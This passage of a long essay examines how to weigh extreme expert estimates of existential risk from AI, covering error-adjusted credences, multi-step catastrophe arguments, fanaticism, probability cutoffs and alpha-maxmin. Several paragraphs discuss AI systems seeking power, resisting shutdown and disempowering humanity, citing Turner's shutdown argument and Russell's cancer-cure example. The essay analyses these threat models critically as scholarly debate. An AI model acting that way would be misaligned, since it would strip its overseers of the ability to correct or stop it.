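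Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability and relied on three arguments. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge. The collider's black holes could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays are harmless only if they lost that charge. If they could lose it, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. People at both ends of the debate about AI defend their estimates in a similar way, but in each case it is difficult to show that the arguments are independent.

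### Zero and very small probabilities

The same formula applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible. P(X|A) is then zero, but if the chance that the argument is unsound and the risk in that case are the same as in the first example, the overall probability is still one in 100,000.

An actual credence of zero is worse, because no evidence can change it. Evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times any number is zero. Suppose each warning in a series multiplies the odds by ten. Someone who starts at one in a million reaches 50% after six warnings and 99.99% after ten, while someone who starts at zero is still at zero after ten thousand. No evidence can change a credence of 100% either. The advice to avoid both, except for matters of pure logic, is called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

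People who answer "zero" may only mean that the risk is too small to bother writing down. One test is to ask what would change their mind. If Marc Andreessen, who gave 0%, would worry even slightly after seeing AI systems seize a country's power grid, his credence isn't zero. Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in a room moving to one corner. The odds against that are a number with more than 10^26 digits. No argument about AI could be reliable enough to support such odds, so he was presumably speaking loosely.

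### When a tiny probability survives

Allowing for error doesn't raise every small probability. The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. Someone who calculates his chance of winning may have misunderstood the lottery, which could be rigged. But there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. If there are 100 million tickets, his chance is still one in 100 million even if the calculation is mistaken, so the estimate doesn't change.

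The fallback risk therefore matters more than the argument. The table shows the fallback risk that each of four estimates of AI risk would require if it rested on an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed.

| Overall estimate | Fallback risk it requires |
|---|---|
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | At most one in 500,000 |
| 0.38% (median XPT superforecaster) | At most 3.8% |
| 95% (Yudkowsky's usual figure) | At least 50% |
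| 99.999999% (Yampolskiy's upper figure) | At least 99.99999% |

The two middle rows are demanding but not absurd. The first and last rows make sense only for someone who would hold almost the same view even without the argument.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues for starting with very low probabilities for dramatic claims about the long-term future, and objects to people who assign such a claim a 1% chance without argument. He invents the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he might give it a probability below 10^−100. There are countless such claims, and most are incompatible with one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. On this view, anyone who wants a higher figure has to provide evidence.

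The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of Thorstad's targets, replied that the time of carols is far less credible than the claims he had in mind. The argument also works much better against detailed stories than against broad outcomes. Any particular story of how AI kills everyone deserves a minute probability, but there are an enormous number of stories in which AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an enormous number in which it doesn't, so counting them can't show which outcome is more likely.

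### The many steps to a catastrophe

Sceptics can also argue that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong. Thorstad reached his figure of 0.00002% while reviewing Carlsmith's six-step report. The table compares their probabilities for each step, conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
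| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% |
| This grows until all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI was coming. Most of the gap between their overall estimates comes from the difficulty of alignment, where Thorstad's figure is 400 times lower, and from full disempowerment, where it is 80 times lower.

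Suppose Thorstad allowed a 10% chance, for each of these two steps, that he was wrong and Carlsmith's 40% was right. If the two mistakes were independent, his overall estimate would rise to about one in 12,500. If both came from a single mistake, it would rise to about one in 1,400. Even a one in 32,000 chance of that shared mistake would roughly double his original estimate. He can reasonably remain far more sceptical than Carlsmith, but an estimate of one in five million requires almost no chance that he has misjudged the problem.

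Thorstad has since explained some of his doubts in more detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many possible goals, but he argues that it doesn't follow that the system would seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system could also be misaligned harmlessly, for instance by caring slightly too much about green tea.

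The usual reply is that developers may fail to give a system the goals they intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is some evidence that modern systems don't interpret instructions as crudely as Russell's example supposes. But a system can answer a moral question correctly and then act differently, so the refusal is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do if left to pursue a goal on its own.

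Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that, in a certain model, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open. Shutting down leaves an agent with few options, so they concluded that many AI systems may resist it. Thorstad imagines giving the agents access to Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there. Either they would, and the danger has an easy fix, or counting options is a poor guide to behaviour.

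Thorstad also argues more generally that the number of harmful goals a system could have doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make any of them more likely. This is a good objection to Turner's argument, but it is also a problem for Thorstad's own argument from the countless things that could happen in the future, because a count of possibilities is a guide to their probabilities only if they are about equally likely.

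Even if Thorstad is right about all of this, he has shown only that some leading arguments for catastrophe fail. His readers would then return to whatever they believed before they heard those arguments, so they would arrive at one in five million only if they had started near it.

### Base rates

A sceptic might defend such a starting point by noting that humanity has survived for about 300,000 years. If natural hazards had carried even a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 5%, so the natural risk is probably below 0.1% per century. But Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the colliders applies here too, since nobody would be around to observe the result if humanity had gone extinct. In any case, advanced AI did not exist for almost all of that time.

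In *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, the participant who defends superforecasters cites deaths from natural pandemics, terrorism and war, as well as the bond market. People who expected to die soon would have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest, but government bonds have sometimes paid less than inflation. Those low returns could be evidence against the highest near-term estimates, because a 10% risk per decade should add about one percentage point to annual interest rates. They don't help assess the lowest estimates, because a 0.4% risk spread over a century would add 0.004 points, which nobody could detect. Bond prices also reflect what investors believe, which may be wrong.

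A commenter on the same dialogue listed other precedents, including the eradication of smallpox and the dominance of *Homo sapiens* over other human species. People will start from a low base rate if they treat AI as a new technology, but from a much higher one if they treat it as a more capable species. Counting past cases cannot show which comparison is right.

### Safety as the outcome that needs explaining

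People with very high estimates reverse the argument about steps. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, puts the chance of disaster from AI within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival requires a long list of successes. Researchers would have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, companies to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, and governments to avoid getting in the way.

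If survival depends on six independent successes with a 60% chance each, its probability is 4.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 95.3%. If catastrophe instead depends on six such steps, its probability is 4.7%. Neither calculation shows which outcome should count as the default.

Both also depend on independence. If one underlying fact, such as humanity's competence, decided all six successes, the chance of survival would be 60%. Soares recognises this. He says the chance of survival can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, and adds that his whole model might be mistaken. His "above 90%" therefore already allows for his own errors, though perhaps not enough. He bases much of his pessimism about competence on the response to Covid-19, which is thin evidence about how people would respond to a different and possibly more obvious danger.

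Another argument is that there are many routes to disaster. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, lists several advantages that AI capable of scientific work could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability. Any one of them might let it quickly outperform us. Five independent routes with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. But these are all routes to superhuman ability, which is only part of what a catastrophe requires. An optimist could accept all of them and still expect such systems to do what people want.

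Carlsmith's six steps could also leave out some routes to disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of the report, gave probabilities for the steps that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. One of his objections was that breaking an argument into stages and multiplying their probabilities can be misleading.

When Carlsmith shared *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online in 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented that a 5% risk implies about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which is a lot of confidence. That is true, but people are at least 95% confident that their house won't burn down this year, and records of other houses justify this without an elaborate theory of fire safety. The disagreement is about what to believe without such records, and restating 5% as 95% doesn't help to settle it.

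### Yampolskiy's case for near certainty

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI expressed on a popular podcast. They found that Yampolskiy and LeCun both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but disagreed about how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

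LeCun argued that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures. He expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as spam filters block junk email, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. This is a reasonable case for expecting most problems to be manageable, but much weaker support for a risk below 0.01%, because past countermeasures often came after an initial disaster, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to develop one.

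Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that guaranteeing safety would be like writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more. He may well be right that nobody can guarantee this. But most bridges never collapse, even though nobody can guarantee that they won't. The lack of a guarantee makes catastrophe nearly certain only if the risk also persists for long enough.

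Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999% might be justified over an unlimited period. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century and reaches his figure after about 1,830 years. But if the risk is 1% in the first century and then halves every century, the total never exceeds about 2%. His estimate therefore depends on the risk not falling over time, and he would have to be almost perfectly certain that it won't. If he allowed even a 1% chance that people eventually learn to control AI, with a total risk of 50% in that case, his estimate would drop to 99.5%.

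### Allowing for error only once

People who give extreme estimates sometimes say they have already accounted for the possibility of being wrong. If they have, applying the formula again counts the same doubt twice. In the earlier example, allowing for a possible flaw in the argument lowered 99% to 81%. Applying the same correction to 81% gives 67%, and repeating it indefinitely brings the estimate down to the fallback risk of 10%, whatever the original argument was.

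Before correcting an extreme estimate, a reader therefore needs to know whether it assumes the argument is sound or gives its author's overall credence. Ord and colleagues' formula can't rule out an overall credence of one in five million or 99.999999%, but it does show what such a credence requires. Anyone who holds one should be able to say how likely their argument is to fail and what they would believe if it did. Soares has given at least a partial answer. If neither question is answered, a reader learns very little more from "99.999999%" than from "very likely".

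## Trimming and the problem of fanaticism

Even a dissenter who is almost certainly wrong may be hard to ignore if the possible losses are large enough. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody can be certain that a dissenter is wrong, so every dissenter deserves some weight.
2. An existential catastrophe could cost an enormous amount, especially if it prevented future generations from existing.
3. The expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss.
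4. If the loss is large enough, one dissenter can therefore settle what everyone should do, however little weight they get.

Trimming blocks the argument at the first step by giving the dissenter no weight. That is hard to defend as a claim about probability, because no evidence can change a credence of zero. A better defence would be that very small probabilities shouldn't govern decisions, even when the stakes are vast. Philosophers call the opposing view fanaticism.

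### What fanaticism claims

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), compares a safe option that has value v for certain with a risky one that has value V with probability ε and is otherwise worth nothing. Fanaticism is the claim that for any ε above zero, however small, and any finite v, some finite V is large enough to make the risky option better.

This means that a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small, but not that every long shot is worth taking. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is a fanatic in this sense, because they prefer the risky option whenever V is greater than v/ε. For example, they would give up saving 1,000 lives for a one in a billion chance of saving more than a trillion.

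The standard example is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor with $2,000 can pay for bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could support blissful lives forever, so the donation has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many of them. A fanatic would fund the research even if that chance were one in 10^100. Wilkinson's intuition is that this can't be right, but he ends up defending fanaticism.

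The same issue arises for losses. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism to include the claim that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Estimates of the loss from extinction can be large enough to make this a practical question. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives. If that figure has even a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10^30 saves 10^20 lives in expectation.

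### The AI pessimist and the lone physicist

Whether trimming is relevant to fanaticism depends on what the other experts think. Suppose nine experts give estimates of existential risk from AI between 1% and 10%, averaging 4%, and a tenth expert estimates 95%. Someone who gives this pessimist a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the average of the other nine, should put the risk at 13.1%. Trimming the pessimist's estimate lowers the figure to 4%.

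Now suppose nine physicists put the risk that a new experiment will destroy the Earth at one in 10^15, and a tenth physicist puts it at 10%. This time the dissenter seems to have only a one in a million chance of being right. The combined risk is then about one in 10 million, compared with one in 10^15 without the dissenter.

In each case, a safety programme would remove one-thousandth of the risk. The same money spent another way would save a million lives for certain. The table shows how many lives the programme would save in expectation.

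| Lives at stake | AI, with the pessimist | AI, without | Experiment, with the physicist | Experiment, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.05 million | 320,000 | 0.8 | almost none |
| 1 trillion | 131 million | 40 million | 100 | almost none |
| 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 | 10 billion | 100 |

Dropping the AI pessimist reverses the decision only if between 7.6 billion and 25 billion lives are at stake. Trimming therefore matters a great deal to someone who counts only the people alive today. But someone who also counts a trillion future lives should fund the programme with or without the pessimist, so trimming doesn't prevent vast stakes from determining the decision. Even at the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the programme would be worth its cost if about 260 billion lives were at stake.

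The AI pessimist's estimate also has almost no effect at a tiny weight. A one in a million chance that the pessimist is right would raise the combined risk only from 4% to 4.0001%. The estimate matters only to people who think it has a reasonable chance of being right, so the objection that tiny probabilities shouldn't govern policy is no reason to drop it. The policy might still require great sacrifices, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, points out that a decision theory can be demanding without being fanatical. For example, insuring a house against a 4% risk of fire is expensive but not fanatical.

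The lone physicist's estimate, by contrast, provides almost the whole case for acting. If 10^20 lives are at stake, funding the programme because of this estimate lets a very unlikely danger outweigh a million certain lives. People usually reject fanaticism to avoid such choices, and trimming the estimate also avoids this one. But trimming is enough to avoid fanaticism only if the decision-maker also treats the other physicists' estimate of one in 10^15 as zero. With 10^52 lives at stake, their estimate alone implies that the programme would save 10^34 lives in expectation.

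Which panel is the better model for AI depends on whose estimates count. Surveys of AI researchers resemble the first panel, since many respondents besides the most pessimistic think the risk is at least a few percent. If someone agrees with Thorstad that the risk is about one in five million and thinks the pessimists are almost certainly wrong, their position is closer to that of the nine physicists.

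Tarsney points out that the fanaticism problem can also arise, for both panels, when the risk is substantial but any action changes it very little. The example programme lowers a 4% risk only to 3.996%, and one person's donation might lower it by one part in a trillion. He compares this to voting, where a candidate may have a good chance of winning but one vote hardly changes that chance. People who object to letting such a small change outweigh a certain benefit are being consistent, but trimming the AI pessimist would only make the change about a third as large.

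### Control without any weight

The maxmin rule judges each option by its worst expected result across the set of priors, so unlike expected value, it doesn't take into account how likely the dissenter is to be right.

Suppose cancelling the experiment would remove the whole risk but lose medical advances that would have saved a million lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the combined risk of one in 10 million amounts to 800 expected deaths, so maximising expected value means going ahead. Cancelling would be better only if the lone physicist had at least a 0.125% chance of being right.

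Under the maxmin rule, the decision-maker cancels because, on the physicist's 10% estimate, going ahead causes 800 million expected deaths in the worst case. As long as that estimate is in the set, the result is the same whether the physicist has a 50% chance of being right or one in a trillion. The result also doesn't depend on counting future generations, so someone can reject fanaticism and still let one dissenter's estimate determine the decision.

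The rule also lets one more dissenter reverse the decision. If an eleventh expert claimed that cancelling the experiment carried an 11% risk of killing everyone, the decision-maker would run the experiment after all, even if nobody else took the claim seriously.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore outcomes whose probabilities are too small. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting.

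People often defend maximising expected value on the grounds that wins and losses average out over many gambles. Monton objects that we only live once, and nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-billion gamble to average out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because countless people are making decisions and some of their long shots will succeed. This reply is reasonable for charitable donations but weaker for gambles with human extinction, because the first loss would end the series of gambles.

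Ignoring small probabilities differs from ignoring people with extreme estimates. A cutoff of one in 100,000 would exclude the lone physicist's warning, because the combined risk is only one in 10 million, but not the AI pessimist's, which adds about nine percentage points to that panel's estimate. Trimming the highest estimate from each panel removes both warnings, so people worried about fanaticism would do better to use a probability cutoff.

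Uncertainty about which expert is right can be combined with ordinary chance, which counts against defending trimming on the grounds that a dissenter's chance of being right is not a real probability. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, a roulette wheel has a 50% chance of being fair and a 50% chance of always landing on black, so the probability of red is 0.5 × 47.37%, or 23.68%. The same calculation works when the uncertainty is about experts. However, an engineer can distinguish a one in a million failure rate from one in a billion, while nobody can make that distinction for the lone physicist's chance of being right. This is a fair reason to distrust any policy that depends on the exact figure.

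### Objections that apply to trimming too

Any cutoff for small probabilities looks arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a long shot just above the cutoff is hardly less objectionable than one just below it. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, a prize with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, while one with a probability of 0.9 in 100,000 is ignored.

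The philosopher Nicholas Smith justified a cutoff by arguing that people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so they must be allowed to treat anything close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would have to apply to the cutoff itself. If people may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those just above it, up to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability.

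Trimming has the same problem. Suppose the rule is to drop any estimate above 50%. If nine experts say 4% and a tenth says 49%, the average is 8.5%. If the tenth raises that estimate to 51%, the average falls to 4%. Dropping one estimate from each end avoids this but creates a different jump. If one expert in ten says 95% and the rest say 4%, the trimmed average is 4%. If a second expert moves to 95%, it becomes 15.4%.

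The effect of ignoring small probabilities also depends on how possibilities are grouped. A 10% risk of extinction over a century averages about one in 365,000 per day. Someone who treated extinction on each day as a separate outcome, and ignored anything below one in 100,000, would ignore the whole 10%. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* calls it mad to ignore a high overall risk for this reason, but says it is hard to see how simple discounting can avoid doing so.

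The result of trimming depends on how experts are grouped. Suppose 90 experts say 4% and ten colleagues at one institute say 95%. Dropping the five highest and five lowest estimates gives an average of 9.1%. If the ten colleagues count as a single estimate because they all learned the same argument from one another, the same rule gives 4%. The right grouping depends on how independent their reasoning is, which trimming doesn't measure.

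Tarsney cites an argument by Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson that someone who consistently ignores small probabilities of catastrophe may make one nearly inevitable in the long run. Suppose a government convenes a panel on each of 100 unrelated dangers, and each panel has one dissenter with a 1% chance of being right that the risk is 50%. Each warning represents a risk of only 0.5%, but together they imply about a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe, all of which the government would miss if it trimmed every panel separately.

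This is the most serious of the three objections because it concerns how many people die rather than how tidy the rule is. Its strength depends on how credible the dissenters are. If each had only a one in a million chance of being right, the 100 warnings together would amount to a risk of one in 20,000.

Ignoring possibilities causes other problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude an improbable state become indifferent to how probable it is and how bad it would be. Likewise, after someone trims the lone physicist's estimate, evidence that makes the physicist's theory 1,000 times as credible has no effect until someone restores the estimate.

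A more careful proposal, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, avoids the grouping problem. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. It therefore leaves out the worst and best outcomes, whereas trimming a panel leaves out the highest and lowest estimates. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* argues that tail discounting probably wouldn't make us ignore near-term extinction, even if extinction were very unlikely, because it falls outside both slices if there is enough probability of something worse and of something better. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a paper in which the philosopher Petra Kosonen likewise argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't make the far future unimportant.

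### The case for fanaticism

If these rules have such awkward results, perhaps fanaticism is not so bad. Wilkinson begins his defence of it by questioning the intuition against it. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who ignore a 1% risk are poor judges of how to respond to a risk of one in a billion.

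Beckstead and Thomas offer a more constructive argument. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

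Anyone who accepts every trade is reckless, or what Wilkinson calls fanatical. Anyone who stops is timid, because they refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

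Timidity can make a choice depend on places that the choice doesn't affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses the planet Kepler-186f, about 500 light-years away, to show how odd this is. Suppose a small population might live there. We can either create a trillion times that many people here if the population exists, or create only that many people in a separate situation that is a trillion times less likely. The larger and likelier benefit seems obviously better.

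But a timid person looks at the total population of both planets. Unlike the larger benefit, the smaller one slightly raises the probability that anyone will exist at all. Beckstead and Thomas show that for some numbers, a timid person won't prefer the larger benefit, even though nothing we do affects Kepler-186f.

Wilkinson makes a related argument about scale. Suppose someone prefers saving 1,000 lives for certain to a one in a billion chance of saving any number, but would give up saving one life for a one in a billion chance of saving some huge number. Multiplying the lives on both sides of the second choice by 1,000 turns it into an instance of the first, so their preference reverses only because the numbers are larger. They could avoid this by never giving up even the smallest certain benefit for a one in a billion chance. But then, somewhere between certainty and one in a billion,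 a tiny drop in probability would have to outweigh any increase in the number of lives saved.

His strongest argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose a safe option adds one unit of value to the world, while a risky option has a 1% chance of adding a vast amount and otherwise adds nothing. The world's total value also includes past events, such as those in the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know little. Suppose our uncertainty about their value follows a Cauchy distribution, the heavy-tailed curve from the discussion of outlier theory, centred on zero with a scale of 100 units.

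The chance that the total will be at least zero is then 50.3% with the safe option and 50.5% with the risky one. If the possible gain is large enough, the risky option also has the better chance of reaching every other total, which makes choosing the safe option very hard to justify. Yet someone who rejects fanaticism at these odds would choose the safe option if they knew the value of the past, whatever it turned out to be. They must therefore prefer the risky option now while knowing that they would switch to the safe one if they studied the Indus Valley long enough to learn that value exactly.

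The same reasoning works for much smaller probabilities if the uncertainty about the past is correspondingly greater. The uncertainty must have a particular shape, and Wilkinson acknowledges that we may know enough in the similar case of ancient Egypt to rule that shape out. But the argument shows that rejecting fanaticism is harder to defend than it first appears.

### What fanatics have to accept

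Fanaticism has serious problems too, especially if infinite value is possible. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a huge finite reward to a certain modest one should also prefer the same chance of an infinite reward. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics should therefore spend their time pursuing tiny chances of infinite value. They can't avoid this conclusion by assuming that opposite possibilities cancel, as when one god might reward a belief that another would punish, because it would be suspiciously convenient if they always cancelled exactly.

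Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants choosing between building an extremely good society and researching ways to produce infinite value. The descendants are nearly certain the research will fail and become more certain every year. Fanatics would probably keep spending nearly everything on it.

Problems arise even when every payoff is finite. The St Petersburg gamble has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on without end. Each possible payment adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Anyone who maximises expected value would therefore trade any payment they received for another go, so they must rank the gamble above every one of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas show that all fanatics face gambles like this unless they give up an even more basic principle.

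Fanaticism also gives the lone physicist an incentive to exaggerate. Someone who can't make a warning more credible can still raise the number of lives at stake from a trillion to 10^20 in one sentence. A sensible listener would give the larger claim less credence, but unless credence falls as fast as the stakes rise, it will still have more influence.

### Limiting how much is at stake

Economists often avoid fanaticism by assuming that utility is bounded, so that beyond some point further gains or losses hardly matter. A bound would lead to different conclusions for the two panels without trimming any estimates. If no catastrophe could count for more than the loss of a trillion lives, the AI programme would be worth its cost even without the pessimist's estimate, and the experiment's programme would not be worth its cost even with the physicist's.

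The limit is hard to choose. With a limit of 10 billion lives, the AI pessimist's estimate would determine whether to fund the programme, but with a limit of 10^20, the physicist's would. A limit also has strange effects when an outcome's value is already close to it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives someone 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close to the limit, increasing the prize to 10^80 years wouldn't make up for one more second of misery on tails. A limit on how bad suffering can be is even less plausible, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

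Climate economists have argued about the same choice. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. It assumes that extreme warming has a heavy-tailed probability distribution and that losses of utility grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, there is no upper limit on how much people today should be willing to give up for a small guaranteed gain in the future.

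The tail can dominate expected loss if probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose utility is −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's, so every tenfold fall in consumption makes utility ten times worse. If a fall to a tenth has a 1% chance, and each further tenfold fall is half as likely as the last, the terms in the expected loss are 0.1, 0.5, 2.5 and so on. Each term is five times the last, so the total has no limit. If each further fall is instead 100 times less likely, the terms are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.112.

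William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under such special conditions, and that the assumption about utility is implausible. Someone who accepted that assumption would spend trillions of dollars to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth. His objection does not require discarding the studies that gave extreme warming the highest probability. Weitzman accepted that limiting the loss would make the answer finite, but the answer would then depend heavily on the limit. In the example, stopping at a thousandth of today's consumption gives an expected loss of 3.1, and stopping at a ten-thousandth gives 15.6.

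Their dispute shows that a tail can determine policy even without a lone dissenter. It also suggests that the disagreement may be about whether losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If they do, the policy depends on the most extreme case anyone includes, and trimming the estimates only changes which case that is.

### Refusing long shots without a rule against them

Limits on utility don't remove every fanatical choice. Tarsney considers someone who thinks that humanity will probably survive and have a future close to the upper limit. Saving one life would then add little expected utility, because the world is probably near the limit already. Preventing extinction would make a large difference, so this person may prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain. Tail discounting has a similar weakness, because it treats a reduction in risk from 50% to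 just under 50% exactly as expected value theory does.

He also proves that no consistent set of preferences can always favour a guaranteed improvement over a small enough shift in probability. Someone might own a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results, each worth 1,001 units. The first trade adds one unit to every result but subtracts 1,001 from the first result. The second trade also adds one unit to every result but subtracts 1,001 from the second result, and so on.

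Suppose someone always prefers one certain unit to a one in 1,000 chance of a larger amount. If they hold 1,000 chances at 1,001 units, exactly one of which will win, they will trade each chance for a certain unit. They are then certain to end up with 1,000 units instead of the 1,001 they would have received without trading, even though they preferred every trade. A government that rejected every unlikely warning for a small certain benefit could make the same mistake.

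Uncertainty about ethics makes fanaticism even harder to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is right and ranks options by a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If any of those utilities has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small that theory's weight. A person with any credence in a fanatical theory would therefore have to act like a fanatic. Similarly, one dissenter's estimate can determine what a whole panel should do, even if it is given a tiny weight.

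One alternative is to follow only the theory that seems most likely to be true, as the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose. In effect, this trims every theory but one. Someone with credences of 34%, 33% and 33% in three theories would ignore two of them, although one of those two is probably right.

Tarsney recommends that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive take a position between fanaticism and its opposite, which permits them to leave some pairs of options unranked. He doesn't argue that this position is better than accepting fanaticism. On this view, funding the lone physicist's programme and refusing to fund it are both rationally permissible. But each choice commits a person to a preference that their later choices have to respect. In the lottery, the owner could accept 999 trades but would then have to decline the last, because accepting it would make them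 certain to end up worse off than when they started. Tarsney concedes that accepting so many trades might reflect an unreasonable attitude to risk, though he doesn't think it is clearly irrational.

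## Ways to keep an extreme estimate without letting it decide

Trimming the 95% estimate from the panel of seven removes its influence on whether to adopt the example policy, which costs 6 units and is worth adopting if the risk is above 12%. Under the maxmin rule, the decision depends on that estimate alone. Several rules fall between these two, and they differ in how much influence they give the estimate.

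### Mixing the worst case with the best

Alpha-maxmin scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities across the set of priors P:

V(a) = α × [min over p in P of E_p U(a)] + (1 − α) × [max over p in P of E_p U(a)]

The decision-maker chooses α, a number from 0 to 1 that represents their degree of pessimism. At α = 1, the method becomes the maxmin rule. Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, trace the idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz.

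The table gives the panel's scores for doing nothing, for the example policy, and for the permanent ban on advanced AI. The ban's loss is 0 if AI would have been catastrophic and 60 if it would have been safe.

| α | Do nothing | Adopt the policy | Ban advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.8 | −8.4 | −5.9 |
| 20% | −19 | −15.5 | −14.4 |
| 50% | −47.5 | −29.8 | −31.5 |
| 100% | −95 | −53.5 | −60 |

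If the only alternative is doing nothing, the policy is the better choice when α is above 12.6%. A decision-maker with a lower α can keep the 95% estimate in the set and still reject the policy.

Alpha-maxmin ranks a permanent ban on advanced AI first when α is between about 8% and 32%, so a fairly optimistic decision-maker would choose the ban, while a very pessimistic one would choose the milder policy. This happens because the ban's best case is the one in which the pessimist is right and the ban gives up almost nothing. At α = 20%, the formula scores doing nothing as if the risk were 19% and the ban as if it were 76%. No single belief about AI could justify both figures, which is a good reason not to use alpha-maxmin to compare policies that do well in opposite circumstances.

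The formula also ignores every estimate between the two extremes. In the group where 1,000 people say 3% and one says 95%, the policy beats doing nothing once α is above 9.8%, and adding another million people at 3% wouldn't change that. An expected-value calculation would give the same 9.8% threshold, but for the credence that the lone pessimist is right. α describes the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty, so it doesn't depend on whether the 95% comes from a careful researcher or a crank.

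### Weighting the estimates

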